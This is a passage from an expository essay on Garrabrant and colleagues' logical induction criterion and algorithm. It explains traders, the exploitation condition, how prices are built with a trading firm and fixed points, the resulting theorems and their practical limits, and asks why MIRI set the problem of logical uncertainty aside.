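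On day n the reasoner posts a price P<sub>n</sub>(φ), a fraction between 0 and 1, for each sentence φ. At a price of 0.75, anyone may buy or sell a share of φ for 75 cents. The share is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so the price serves as the reasoner's probability for φ. A program must be able to compute the whole sequence of prices. Writing the probabilities day by day separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out later. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they would have to count if the sum had fourteen 1s.

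A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy of each of finitely many sentences, as a function of all the prices up to and including that day's:

T<sub>n</sub> = ξ<sub>1</sub>·(φ<sub>1</sub> − P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>1</sub>)) + … + ξ<sub>k</sub>·(φ<sub>k</sub> − P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>k</sub>)).

Here ξ<sub>i</sub> is the number of shares of φ<sub>i</sub> the trader buys, with a negative number meaning that it sells, and each bracket stands for buying one share at the day's price. The seller receives the price now and owes a dollar if the sentence is true. A trader may sell shares it does not own. For example, a simple trader could look at φ and "not not φ" every day, buy shares of whichever is cheaper, and sell the same number of shares of the more expensive one.

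The criterion covers only traders that run in polynomial time, meaning that a program can write out the trader's strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Such a trader can calculate more each day, but it cannot double the amount every day.

The numbers ξ<sub>i</sub> must also be continuous functions of the prices, so that a tiny change in price causes only a tiny change in the order. Continuity is needed because the reasoner will choose its prices in view of the traders' strategies, while the traders' orders depend on those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a sentence χ which states that χ itself costs less than 50 cents in this market. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share pays a dollar, but at 50 cents or more, χ is false and the share pays nothing. A trader that switched abruptly from buying below 50 cents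 to selling at 50 cents or above would therefore win at any price the reasoner chose.

The continuity requirement rules out this trader. A similar trader that is permitted could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and shift evenly from buying to selling in between, making no trade at exactly 50 cents. In effect, traders can read prices only to a limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues build the permitted functions from prices and fractions, using addition, multiplication, the larger of two numbers, and a form of division in which the divisor is always at least 1.

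### What a trader's holdings are worth

Judging whether a trader is winning requires a way to value bets on unsettled sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues do this with "worlds". A world W labels every sentence φ either true, written W(φ) = 1, or false, written W(φ) = 0. It is plausible on day n if it labels every sentence in D<sub>n</sub> true and follows the rules for the logical connectives. For example, "φ and ψ" must be true exactly when both parts are, and "not φ" must be true exactly when φ is false.

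Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible. "The π machine prints odd" and "the π machine prints even" count as separate units under the logical connectives, so a world in which both are true stays plausible until the deductive process produces something that rules it out. A general theorem such as "no number is both odd and even" is not enough by itself, because it too counts as a single unit. The deductive process must also produce the theorem about this particular machine. The definition turns Soares and Fallenstein's idea of working with whatever looks consistent so far into a test that a computer can run on any finite set of sentences.

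In a given world, the value of everything a trader has bought and sold by day n is

V<sub>n</sub>(W) = Σ<sub>i≤n</sub> Σ<sub>φ</sub> T<sub>i</sub>[φ]·(W(φ) − P<sub>i</sub>(φ)),

where T<sub>i</sub>[φ] is the number of shares of φ bought on day i. Each share counts for its payout in that world minus the price on the day of the trade.

In an example adapted from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trades cost it $2.47. If the deductive process has delivered 1+1=2 but has not settled Goldbach's conjecture, the holdings are worth, after subtracting that cost, 53 cents in plausible worlds where the conjecture is true and $1.53 in those where it is false. If the process has not yet delivered 1+1=2,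 that sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and in the worst of them the trader is down $6.47.

### The criterion

A trader exploits the reasoner if the values V<sub>n</sub>(W), taken over every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion says that no polynomial-time trader exploits the reasoner, and any sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues' slides for an August 2016 talk by Critch state the condition as follows: for every polynomial-time trader, if the lowest plausible worth is above −∞, the highest plausible worth is below +∞.

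The lower bound excludes traders who get rich only by risking unlimited losses. Someone who doubles the stake after every loss will be ahead after the first win, but a long enough plausible losing streak would push their debts past any limit. Such a trader does not exploit the reasoner, however much it wins. EvOp's gambler fails in the same way, because when it bets 1,000 times before seeing the coin, it risks losing all 1,000 bets.

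### Two exclusive claims at 0.70 and 0.60

Suppose a program prints one number, and the reasoner prices "it prints 0" at 0.70 and "it prints 1" at 0.60. A trader that sells one share of each collects $1.30 and will owe an amount that depends on the world.

| World | Trader owes | Value of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| It prints 0 and not 1 | $1.00 | +$0.30 |
| It prints 1 and not 0 | $1.00 | +$0.30 |
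| It prints neither | $0.00 | +$1.30 |
| It prints both | $2.00 | −$0.70 |

Once the deductive process has shown that the claims exclude each other, the last row no longer applies. The trader then owes at most a dollar and is sure to keep at least 30 cents, which is enough for a classical Dutch book. But if the trader does this only once, the reasoner's mistake doesn't violate the criterion, because the trade is never worth more than $1.30.

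If the reasoner never corrects the two prices, the trader can sell one share of each every day. After n days with the exclusivity proved, its holdings are worth at least 0.30n dollars in every plausible world. Their value has a lower bound but no upper bound, so the trader exploits the reasoner. Smaller errors can also be exploited if they persist. If the two prices add up to at least 1 + ε infinitely often, for some fixed ε > 0, a trader can wait for those days and collect about ε each time.

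A trader's holdings can gain value even if the claims it bets on are never settled. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that pays $5 for ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, where the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but will never prove either one alone. Once "φ or ψ" appears in the deductive process, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, because at least one of the two sentences is true in each.

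Until someone proves that the program cannot print both numbers, the fourth row is still possible, and each sale could lose 70 cents. Suppose the proof arrives on day 100 and the trader has made one sale a day since day 1. On day 99, its holdings could be worth as little as −$69.30. On day 100, after one more sale, they are worth at least $30, and they gain at least another 30 cents every day that the prices stay the same. The trader still exploits the reasoner, because its possible losses never exceeded $69.30. If no proof ever arrives, the possible loss keeps growing by 70 cents a day, and the trader does not count as exploiting the reasoner.

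An endless supply of new pairs is harder to exploit. Let the nth pair be the claims that the program prints 0 on input n and that it prints 1. Suppose the reasoner prices the claims in the nth pair at 0.70 and 0.60 on day n, and the proof that they can't both be true arrives only on day 2<sup>n</sup>. By day 1,000, a trader who sells every pair will have proofs for only nine. The other 991 sales could each lose 70 cents, so the trader's holdings could be worth −$691, and this possible debt grows without limit.

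A trader does better if it sells one pair, waits for the proof, and only then sells another. It never risks more than 70 cents and makes at least 30 cents on each pair, so if the prices do not improve, it exploits the reasoner. It would trade on days 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so its profits would grow slowly, but the criterion sets no deadline. (A trader that has to run in polynomial time might notice a proof late, but this only delays the outcome.) The reasoner must therefore eventually learn to price new pairs sensibly on the day they appear, long before their proofs, instead of only correcting each pair when its proof arrives. EvOp also waited for one answer before counting the next prediction. Here no rule forces traders to wait, but if they don't, their possible losses may grow without limit.

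### What is weaker than a Dutch book

Ramsey and de Finetti would fault the reasoner as soon as a Dutch book against it exists, whether or not anybody could find it. By their standard, the prices 0.70 and 0.60 are irrational on day 1, and a single sale is enough to show it. Garrabrant and colleagues set a weaker standard in two ways. First, they consider only strategies that a polynomial-time program can produce, so a bet that depends on an undiscovered fact about π counts only if an efficient method would lead a trader to it. Second, they allow the reasoner to lose money, even with certainty, as long as no such trader can win without limit while keeping its own possible losses limited. Yuan described the result as a weak "no Dutch book" condition.

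Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition. For example, one could allow only traders whose running time grows in proportion to n<sup>2</sup>. The reasoner would then have fewer traders to guard against, so it could run faster, but the weaker criterion would allow it to miss more patterns.

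In another respect, the criterion is stricter than the classical one. A Dutch book has to win in every possible case, whereas a trader with limited losses exploits the reasoner if it could win without limit in worlds that are plausible at the time. Suppose a reasoner knew every answer from the start and priced all false sentences at 0. A trader could collect free shares in unrelated false sentences that take longer and longer to refute. It would risk nothing, and as it accumulated unrefuted shares, its worth would grow without limit in a world where those sentences were all true. The all-knowing reasoner therefore fails the criterion, even though no trader ever makes money from it. A logical inductor has to keep some doubt about a claim until it has grounds to drop that doubt, either from the deductive process or from a pattern in what the process has delivered.

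The case for the criterion therefore differs from the case for the probability laws. Ramsey and de Finetti could point to a sure loss and ask why anyone would accept it, but a logical inductor can accept sure losses for a million days and still meet the criterion if it stops afterwards. Hacking and Eells had hoped that a reasoner who was hard to exploit in practice would also reason well in other ways, and Garrabrant and colleagues base most of their case on confirming this. They designed the algorithm to be computable and hard to exploit, then proved that this gives it ten other properties from a list of what people had wanted in such a reasoner.

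### Building the prices

None of this shows that a logical inductor exists. The reasoner has to keep infinitely many traders with different strategies from exploiting a single set of prices. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues combines all the traders into one and then sets each day's prices so that this combined trader can gain almost nothing.

The algorithm begins with a list of the traders. No program can tell in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. For each pair, it runs the program on the input n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid strategy in that time, the trader uses it on day n, and otherwise the trader does nothing that day. The list therefore contains every polynomial-time trader and no others.

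The algorithm next caps each trader's losses. Adding up uncapped traders would not work, because one reckless trader could lose so much that it cancelled out another's winnings. For each whole number of dollars b, the algorithm makes a copy of the trader with a budget of b. The copy stops trading for good if the original's holdings have ever been worth −b or less in a world plausible at the time. Otherwise it makes the same trades as the original, scaled down where necessary by the factor

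min<sub>W</sub> 1 / max(1, L<sub>W</sub> / (b + V<sub>W</sub>)),

where W runs over the plausible worlds, L<sub>W</sub> is what today's trade would lose in W, and V<sub>W</sub> is the value of the earlier trades there. Suppose the budget is $10, the earlier trades have lost $7 in some plausible world, and today's trade could lose another $6 in it. The trader has $3 left in that world, so the copy makes half the trade. No copy can ever lose more than its budget in a plausible world. If the original would never have come close to losing b dollars, the copy trades exactly as the original does.

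The copies then go into a single combined trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm. The copy of the kth trader with budget b gets the weight 2<sup>−k−b</sup>:

F<sub>n</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>b</sub> 2<sup>−k−b</sup> · (trade on day n by trader k with budget b).

A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars, and the weights shrink fast enough that the whole firm can lose at most Σ<sub>k</sub> 2<sup>−k</sup> · Σ<sub>b</sub> b·2<sup>−b</sup> = 1 × 2 = 2 dollars. A computer can evaluate the sum over traders and budgets, even though it has infinitely many terms. Trader k joins only on day k, so there are at most n traders on day n. Once a budget is larger than anything a trader could have lost so far, it has no effect, so the algorithm can treat all of that trader's copies with larger budgets as one.

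The next step is to find prices at which the firm cannot profit. In the simplest case, the firm trades in only one sentence and buys T(p) shares of it at a price p. A rule then moves the price from p to p + T(p), stopping at 0 or 1 if it would go beyond. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that adding a number of shares to a price makes no economic sense, but where the rule leaves the price unchanged, the firm cannot profit in any world. At such a price, the firm either trades nothing, buys at exactly 1, or sells at exactly 0. Buying at 1 can't make money because a share never pays more than a dollar, and selling at 0 can't because the firm receives nothing for the share.

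With k sentences, the possible sets of prices form a k-dimensional cube, and the rule maps this cube to itself. The rule is continuous because the traders' strategies are, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one set of prices unchanged, and those prices are suitable.

One simple trader sells p + q − 1 shares of each claim in the earlier example whenever their prices, p and q, add up to more than 1. At 0.70 and 0.60 it sells 0.30 shares of each, and the rule moves the prices to 0.40 and 0.30. At those prices the trader does nothing, so the prices don't change. The same is true at 0.55 and 0.45, and at any other prices that add up to 1 or less. Because this trader uses only the fact that the claims are mutually exclusive, it leaves the reasoner free to pick any of these prices, but other traders in the firm may push them toward particular values.

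Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no way to compute it exactly, and the prices there need not be fractions. The algorithm therefore searches for an approximation, going through all possible sets of fractional prices until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n in every world. The search always ends because, by continuity, any prices close enough to the fixed point meet this bound. To test a set of prices, the algorithm only has to check the finitely many ways of making the sentences in the firm's trade true or false.

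Each day, the algorithm works out the firm's strategy from the past prices, searches for new prices to suit that strategy, and adds them to the record. It can choose the prices after the strategy because the strategy is a formula for how the firm will respond to any prices.

### Why no trader can beat it

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that some polynomial-time trader exploits the prices that this algorithm produces.

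1. The trader is on the list, say in place k. The firm ignores it until day k, but the trades it misses before then can change its worth only by a limited amount, so it still has limited losses and unlimited possible gains.
2. Because its losses are limited, they stay below some whole number of dollars b. The copy with that budget trades exactly as the trader does, and so also exploits the reasoner.
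3. The firm includes this copy with the weight 2<sup>−k−b</sup>, and all its other copies together can lose at most $2. In every plausible world, then, the firm is worth at least 2<sup>−k−b</sup> times what the copy is worth, minus 2. If the copy's possible worth has no upper limit, neither does the firm's.
4. But the prices allow the firm to gain at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n. Over all days its gains come to less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, in any world.

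The last two steps contradict each other, so no such trader exists. The weight in step 3 can be tiny. It is 1/256 for the third trader on the list with a budget of $5, and far smaller for most traders. The argument still works because any fixed positive fraction of an unlimited gain is unlimited. But the proof reveals little about how long the reasoner takes to learn, because a trader with a tiny weight may have to win an enormous amount before it affects the firm's trades, and therefore the prices.

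Theorems affect the prices only through the caps on traders' losses. The search for prices doesn't use the deductive process, because the firm must gain almost nothing in every world, plausible or not. One trader's winnings in a given world therefore come almost entirely from other traders' losses there. As theorems come in, traders that have bet on falsehoods run out of budget, and traders that have bet well can make larger trades. For example, a proof that two claims exclude each other rules out the worlds where both are true, in which traders who sold both would have lost money. Those traders can then place larger orders, which the algorithm must take into account when it finds the next day's prices.

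## What the theorems guarantee and whether they matter in practice

*Logical Induction* proves a long series of theorems to show that prices that are hard to exploit are also good guesses. Most of the proofs work by supposing that a logical inductor's prices lack some desirable property, then describing a polynomial-time trader that would exploit them. The theorems assume that the axioms are consistent but otherwise follow from the criterion alone, so they apply to every logical inductor, including any better algorithm that someone finds later.

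### Where the prices end up

The price of each sentence eventually converges. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time. The trader would only have to limit how many shares it held at once to keep its possible losses bounded.

Write P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) for the price at which φ settles. These final prices meet three conditions:

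- If the axioms prove φ, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) = 1.
- If the axioms disprove φ, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) = 0.
- If the axioms prove that φ and ψ are not both true, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ or ψ) = P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) + P<sub>∞</sub>(ψ).

Gaifman's result implies that prices meeting these conditions are coherent, so in the limit a logical inductor has the beliefs of a logically omniscient reasoner. This is the least surprising of the theorems, because Demski's random theories already had the same property, and a program can meet the first condition by pricing every sentence at 0 until it finds a proof and at 1 afterward.

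If the axioms leave φ undecided, its final price is strictly between 0 and 1. If the price sank towards 0, a trader could buy one share when it fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would collect an unlimited number of shares for less than a dollar in total, and because nobody can ever refute φ, there would always be plausible worlds in which every share pays out. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the final price of such a sentence is at least C·2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup>, where C is a fixed positive number and κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that writes out φ.

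Solomonoff's predictor has a similar preference for simplicity, and the two are closely related. Suppose we add symbols to the language that stand for a sequence of bits, and the axioms imply nothing about them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the final probability of any finite string x of these bits satisfies

P<sub>∞</sub>(x) > C·M(x),

where M(x) is Solomonoff's weight for x and C is again a fixed positive number. The reverse is false: no constant makes M keep up with P<sub>∞</sub> on every string. One difference is that the final prices give some probability to the complete theories that extend the axioms of arithmetic, while Solomonoff's predictor gives them none.

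Because of this open-mindedness, a logical inductor never becomes certain of some true general laws. By Gödel's theorem, the Peano axioms can't prove their own consistency, so a logical inductor that learns from Peano proofs always gives their consistency a probability below 1. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it gives on day n to the axioms yielding no contradiction within f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Similarly, if a program runs forever but no one can prove it, the inductor always gives some probability to the program eventually stopping, but the probability it gives on day n to the program stopping within f(n) steps approaches 0.

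### Good guesses before the proofs arrive

More important for logical uncertainty is what happens while the proofs are still out of reach. Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on be theorems that a program can write out in polynomial time. The theorem called provability induction is that

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) → 1 as n → ∞.

The proofs can be arbitrarily long. For example, suppose that a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but that the axioms can't prove this in general. They can still prove it for each input n, because one can run the program on n and check the output. The claim about input n is quick to write down even if the run takes longer than the age of the universe. For large enough n, the logical inductor gives that claim a probability close to 1 by day n, without waiting for the run to finish. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy,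 who learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's often unproved conjectures after checking enough of them.

Comparing the nth sentence with the nth day, rather than using another pace, makes little difference to the guarantee. If a program can list the theorems efficiently, it can also list the even-numbered and odd-numbered ones separately. Provability induction applies to both lists, so the logical inductor eventually keeps up with two theorems a day. The same argument works for any rate that grows as a polynomial in n.

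Many sequences have no such pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the claims that the digit of π in position Ack(n,n) is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast: on the usual definition its values here begin 3, 7, 61, and the fourth is far too large to write out. To say that the claims look random to a logical inductor, they consider every way of giving the claims weights w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, such that the weights add up to infinity and a polynomial-time program can write a continuous formula for each weight in terms of the prices so far. A sequence of claims that the axioms can settle is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such choice,

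(w<sub>1</sub>t<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>t<sub>n</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>) → p,

where t<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the ith claim is true and 0 if it is false. In other words, no efficient way of picking out claims finds a group that is true more or less often than the rest. If a program can also write out the claims in polynomial time, then

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) → p.

If the far digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, p is 1/10 and the logical inductor learns to assign a probability of 10 per cent. It can do this without a proof that the digits are unpredictable, but we would need such a proof to be sure that it will.

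The trader that enforces this is easy to describe. Suppose that p is 1/10 but the price on the day is 5 cents or less infinitely often. The trader works as follows:

1. It buys when a claim is cheap. At 5 cents or less it buys as much as its limit permits, and it tapers its order to nothing at 7.5 cents, so that the strategy is continuous.
2. It never holds more than one share in total of claims that might still be unsettled. This limits what it can lose while waiting.
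3. It may not have time to check whether the deductive process has settled a claim. On day n it therefore spends only a limited number of steps checking, and counts the claim as unsettled if it runs out. This can delay its next purchase but never stops it for good.
4. The amounts it buys are themselves one of the permitted choices of weights, so about a tenth of its shares eventually pay a dollar. Each share cost at most 7.5 cents.

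Once the trader has bought a large enough number N of shares, it is ahead by at least 0.0125N − 1 dollars in every plausible world. Since N grows without limit, the trader exploits the reasoner, so no logical inductor can price the claims this way. A similar trader sells if the prices are too high. Provability induction is the special case in which p is 1, because any weighting of a list of theorems puts weight only on true sentences.

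Another theorem extends this to relations between claims. Suppose that a program produces seven claims a day and the axioms imply that exactly three of them are true, but nobody can tell which. Over time, the sum of each day's seven prices will approach 3. One claim's price may fall because the claim seems to imply something unlikely, but others may rise, and the total stays close to 3. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for all constraints of this kind, including implications and other inequalities between probabilities, as long as a program can list the constraints in polynomial time. One set of prices can therefore respect both logical relations and frequencies, which MIRI's earlier methods could not do.

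### Calibration and beliefs about its own beliefs

Forecasters are well calibrated if about 80 per cent of the claims they give an 80 per cent chance turn out to be true. A logical inductor has a similar property on any sequence of claims that can be listed efficiently and that the axioms can prove or disprove. If it gives infinitely many of these claims a probability of about 80 per cent on the day each comes up, and the share of those that are true converges, the limit is about 80 per cent.

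The share may never settle, even for a good forecaster. Suppose the claims come in ever larger blocks, and every claim in a block is equivalent to the same claim that a far digit of π is even. Each new block can then swing the share from mostly true to mostly false or back, even if the reasoner rightly says 50 per cent throughout. The same problem arises with the repeated bets on coin tosses that EvOp was designed to handle. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the share keeps returning to about the right value. A separate theorem shows that the prices still approach 50 cents if the digits are unpredictable enough.

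Calibration is also easy to fake. A reasoner whose 80 per cent predictions come true too rarely can fix its record by giving 80 per cent to some claims it is sure of. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove the stronger result that no efficient rule for choosing among the predictions, even one that uses the prices, can find a group whose prices are too high or too low on average in the long run. This holds if the share of true claims in the group settles down, or if an efficient program can find out how the earlier claims in the group turned out before the next one is due.

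A logical inductor can also make predictions about its own prices. For claims such as "the price of φ on day n is between 60 and 70 cents", it learns to give high probabilities to true claims and low probabilities to false ones, except when the price is very close to 60 or 70 cents. Sentences about their own prices are harder. Let χ<sub>n</sub> be the sentence "the price of χ<sub>n</sub> on day n is below 50 cents". Then P<sub>n</sub>(χ<sub>n</sub>) approaches 0.5 as n grows. Traders buy χ<sub>n</sub> if its price is clearly below 50 cents and sell it if the price is clearly above, so the price ends up so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can predict which side it will be on.

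If the sentence mentions 80 cents instead, the price approaches 80 cents, and if the share of such sentences that are true converges, it converges to 80 per cent. A friend with a precise brain scanner might ask how likely you are to give this very claim a probability below 80 per cent at ten o'clock tomorrow. Becoming confident that the claim is true would make it false, and vice versa. The only stable response is to stay so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell which side of it the scanner will show.

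The theorem on self-trust concerns later prices. Roughly,

P<sub>now</sub>(φ, given that P<sub>later</sub>(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes in the long run". A logical inductor may think φ unlikely today. But if we ask how likely φ is supposing that it will later give φ more than 95 per cent, it learns to answer at least 95 per cent. Trust of this kind is what MIRI's work on Vingean reflection needed.

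The exact statement of the theorem avoids a problem with self-referential sentences. Let φ state that its own later price will be below 50 cents. If the later price is assumed to be 50 cents or more, φ is false, and a logical inductor assigns it almost no probability. If the later price is assumed only to be extremely close to 50 cents, the inductor assigns φ a probability of about 50 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues use a condition that switches on gradually, so that the theorem allows for both results.

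### What the theorems leave open on any particular day

All these results describe what happens eventually. Provability induction means that for any margin of error there is a day N after which the prices stay within it, but the theorem puts no limit on N. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that replacing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days with nonsense, such as a price of 0 for every sentence on day 23, still leaves a logical inductor, so the criterion alone doesn't rule out any price on a day chosen in advance. In one of their examples, a logical inductor prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent on day 17. The usual formula would then make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200 per cent.

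The introduction to "Logical Induction" calls the result a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" account of how to manage logical uncertainty. The paper acknowledges that the algorithm wastes resources, does not decide what to think about, and has properties that hold only in the limit or with poor bounds on how soon they appear.

The algorithm is wasteful because it is so general. It receives theorems in a form like "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true", with nothing to show which sentences are about primes and which are about programs, and it finds both patterns and probabilities by brute force. Users also cannot steer it, so someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture cannot direct it to sentences that might bear on that problem. Garrabrant and colleagues speculate that a separate program could make such choices by consulting a partly trained logical inductor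 about which facts are likely to be related, but they did not develop the idea.

"Logical Induction" gives no estimate of the algorithm's running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the possible prices. The paper predicts that a logical inductor that does more work each day could generally need fewer days to approach its final prices. It leaves the terms of that trade-off as an open problem, but proves that no logical inductor has a computable bound on how many days it will need.

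Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence φ, a day after which φ's price stays within 25 cents of its final price.

1. Given any sentence φ, we could calculate that day, run the logical inductor past it, and read the price. We answer "yes" if the price is above 50 cents and "no" otherwise.
2. If the axioms prove φ, the final price is a dollar, so the price we read is at least 75 cents and we answer "yes". If they disprove φ, the price we read is at most 25 cents and we answer "no". For undecided sentences it doesn't matter what we answer.
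3. We would then have an algorithm that always answers and that separates the provable sentences from the disprovable ones.
4. But no such algorithm exists. If it did, we could write a program q that applies it to the sentence "q prints 0", then prints 1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if the answer is "no". (Programs can refer to their own code by a standard technique.) Because q finishes, the axioms prove what it prints. If the answer is "yes", q prints 1, so the algorithm has said "yes" to a disprovable sentence. If the answer is "no", q prints 0, so the algorithm has said "no" to a provable one.

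Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger version, in which the program must supply a correct deadline only for theorems. They run two searches in parallel, one for a proof of φ and one for a day on which φ's price is too low even though the deadline for theorems has passed. If φ is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its final price is below a dollar, so the second search eventually succeeds. Together, the searches would decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which no algorithm can do.

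### Is an eventual guarantee worth having?

A guarantee that something will eventually happen can have no practical value. A program that prints every possible string of symbols will eventually print a proof of any given theorem, but that doesn't make it useful for doing mathematics. Similarly, a logical inductor might be of little use on a real computer if its prices may be nonsense for the first trillion days.

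One answer is that the theorems are an existence proof. Before 2016, it was unclear whether any program could have all these properties at once, and results on priors over sentences had shown that other attractive combinations were impossible. Much of the theory of machine learning is similar. By a standard theorem, a learner that picks the rule with the fewest errors on its examples will come close to the best rule available, provided the set of rules is not too rich. For neural networks, finding that rule exactly is computationally intractable in general, so engineers use gradient descent, whose success the theorem does not explain. Few people consider the theorem worthless for that reason. Garrabrant and colleagues make a similar comparison with Solomonoff induction, which nobody can run, although its basic scheme of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in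 practical statistics.

The comparison with machine learning is imperfect, however. The learning theorem comes with a formula for how many examples are enough, and an engineer whose method works but is too slow can look for a faster one. For logical induction, no program can calculate how many days are enough, and a faster algorithm would not change that. Even if each day's calculation took a second, we would have no general way to tell when to trust the price of a sentence.

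This objection is correct, but it applies to far more than logical induction. The simpler impossibility argument above assumes only that the final probabilities are 1 for provable sentences and 0 for disprovable ones. Demski's method has the same limitation, and so will any computable successor that is coherent in the limit. So it would be unreasonable to demand a theory of logical uncertainty with a deadline for every sentence. The argument does not rule out deadlines for narrower classes of sentences, but the 2016 theorems do not provide any.

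We also can't expect a day after which no trader makes significant profits. On any day, some trader's program will contain a fact that the reasoner has had no chance to discover, and that trader can multiply its money by betting on it. Ordinary Bayesian learning has a related limitation. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first million observations, those observations can't distinguish between them.

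We can put an upper limit on the total size of the reasoner's mistakes. In the standard algorithm, the trading firm never makes as much as $1, and its copies of other traders never lose more than $2 altogether, so a copy with weight w can never be worth more than 3/w dollars in any plausible world. A trader's weight in the firm works like starting wealth, and a trader with more weight can win less before the prices adjust.

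A trader could sell two mutually exclusive claims whenever their prices add up to $1.30 or more, then wait for a proof before selling another pair. It would never risk more than 70 cents, so a budget of $1 is enough. If the trader is third on the list, its copy with that budget has a weight of 1/16 and can't win more than $48. Each sale makes at least 30 cents, so it can exploit this mistake by the reasoner at most 160 times, a limit we can calculate in advance. If the same trader is hundredth on the list, the limit rises to about 2.5 × 10<sup>31</sup>.

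The order of the list therefore matters a lot. One could put the traders with the shortest programs first, as Solomonoff did with hypotheses, on the grounds that simple patterns are more likely to be useful. The printing program has no comparable way to favour good proofs. But nobody has shown that the patterns we care about correspond to traders early enough in the list for the limits to be small.

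Limiting the number of mistakes also doesn't limit how long the prices can stay wrong. If the proof for the nth pair arrives on day 2<sup>n</sup>, this trader makes its sixth sale on day 2<sup>65,536</sup>. Even with a limit of 160 mistakes, the prices could stay wrong for longer than any physical process could last. A cleverer trader might force a correction sooner by spreading small bets over many pairs, but it would also have to wait for proofs before it could risk more.

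Another weakness is that the criterion is defined relative to one deductive process, such as a particular way of listing the theorems of arithmetic. If the people who built a reasoner already knew what that process would output, some of the reasoner's success could be due to what they wrote into it. The criterion is therefore interesting mainly when the same method must meet it for any deductive process. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does so. It works equally well with a program that lists theorems of set theory, and they suggest that it could learn from a webcam in much the same way. The weakness is therefore more in the wording of the criterion than in the result.

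The existence proof stands, but it gives no assurance about any usable amount of time. The limits on traders' winnings give some, but only for traders near the top of the list. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an experiment that would test practical value more directly. It would use gradient descent to find roughly stable prices for a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, then check whether those prices respect logical patterns. They called this an empirical question that nobody had yet tested. Finding stable prices is hard even for a modest set of traders, so a practical method might have to be quite different.

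### Did impracticality take the problem off the list?

MIRI's researchers knew from the start that their solution to logical uncertainty was useless in practice. On 12 September 2016, the day it released the paper, MIRI announced that the algorithm was "theoretical rather than practical" and presented it as a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory. Its impracticality was therefore not a later discovery that could explain why they lost interest in logical uncertainty, which kept its own category for another eighteen months.

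In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein wanted an ideal, like Shannon's chess player, against which people could judge practical methods, and they left the practical methods for later. An algorithm that is far too slow to use can still meet that standard. MIRI's announcement also suggested a use that needs only a model of a person's reasoning. An AI system that learns what people want by watching them should not conclude that someone who makes a losing chess move wanted to lose. To avoid this, its designers need a model of a person who knows the rules but has not worked out all their consequences, and logical induction might provide an idealised one.

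Impracticality does raise a more serious doubt about whether logical induction can serve the same purpose as Shannon's ideal player. The ideal player has a definite move in any chess position, and in simple positions programmers can compare a shortcut's move with it. The logical induction criterion doesn't determine whether the price on any given day is good or bad, so programmers can't use it in the same way to grade a method that runs for a limited time. They could instead compare the method's prices with the standard algorithm's, but the standard algorithm's prices depend on an arbitrary list of traders. If the aim was a standard for judging practical systems, logical induction came less close to providing one than the comparison with chess suggests.

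Even so, impracticality would have been a reason to keep working on the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues listed efficiency among the properties that a good method should have, and said that theirs lacked it. Efficiency would normally be the next item on a research agenda. Impracticality is an even worse explanation for the omission from the 2022 list, because Yudkowsky devoted that list to problems that people were not on course to solve in practice in time, and a solution that nobody can use leaves a problem unsolved in practice. For impracticality to explain the disappearance, MIRI's researchers would also have had to conclude that nobody could make the theory usable in time, or that safe AI systems could do without it.

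## Which parts of the problem were left unsolved

Logical induction may have solved enough of logical uncertainty for MIRI to stop treating it as a separate problem. The argument would be that the main question was what counts as good reasoning under logical uncertainty, the logical induction criterion answers it, and the rest belongs to decision theory or some other subject.

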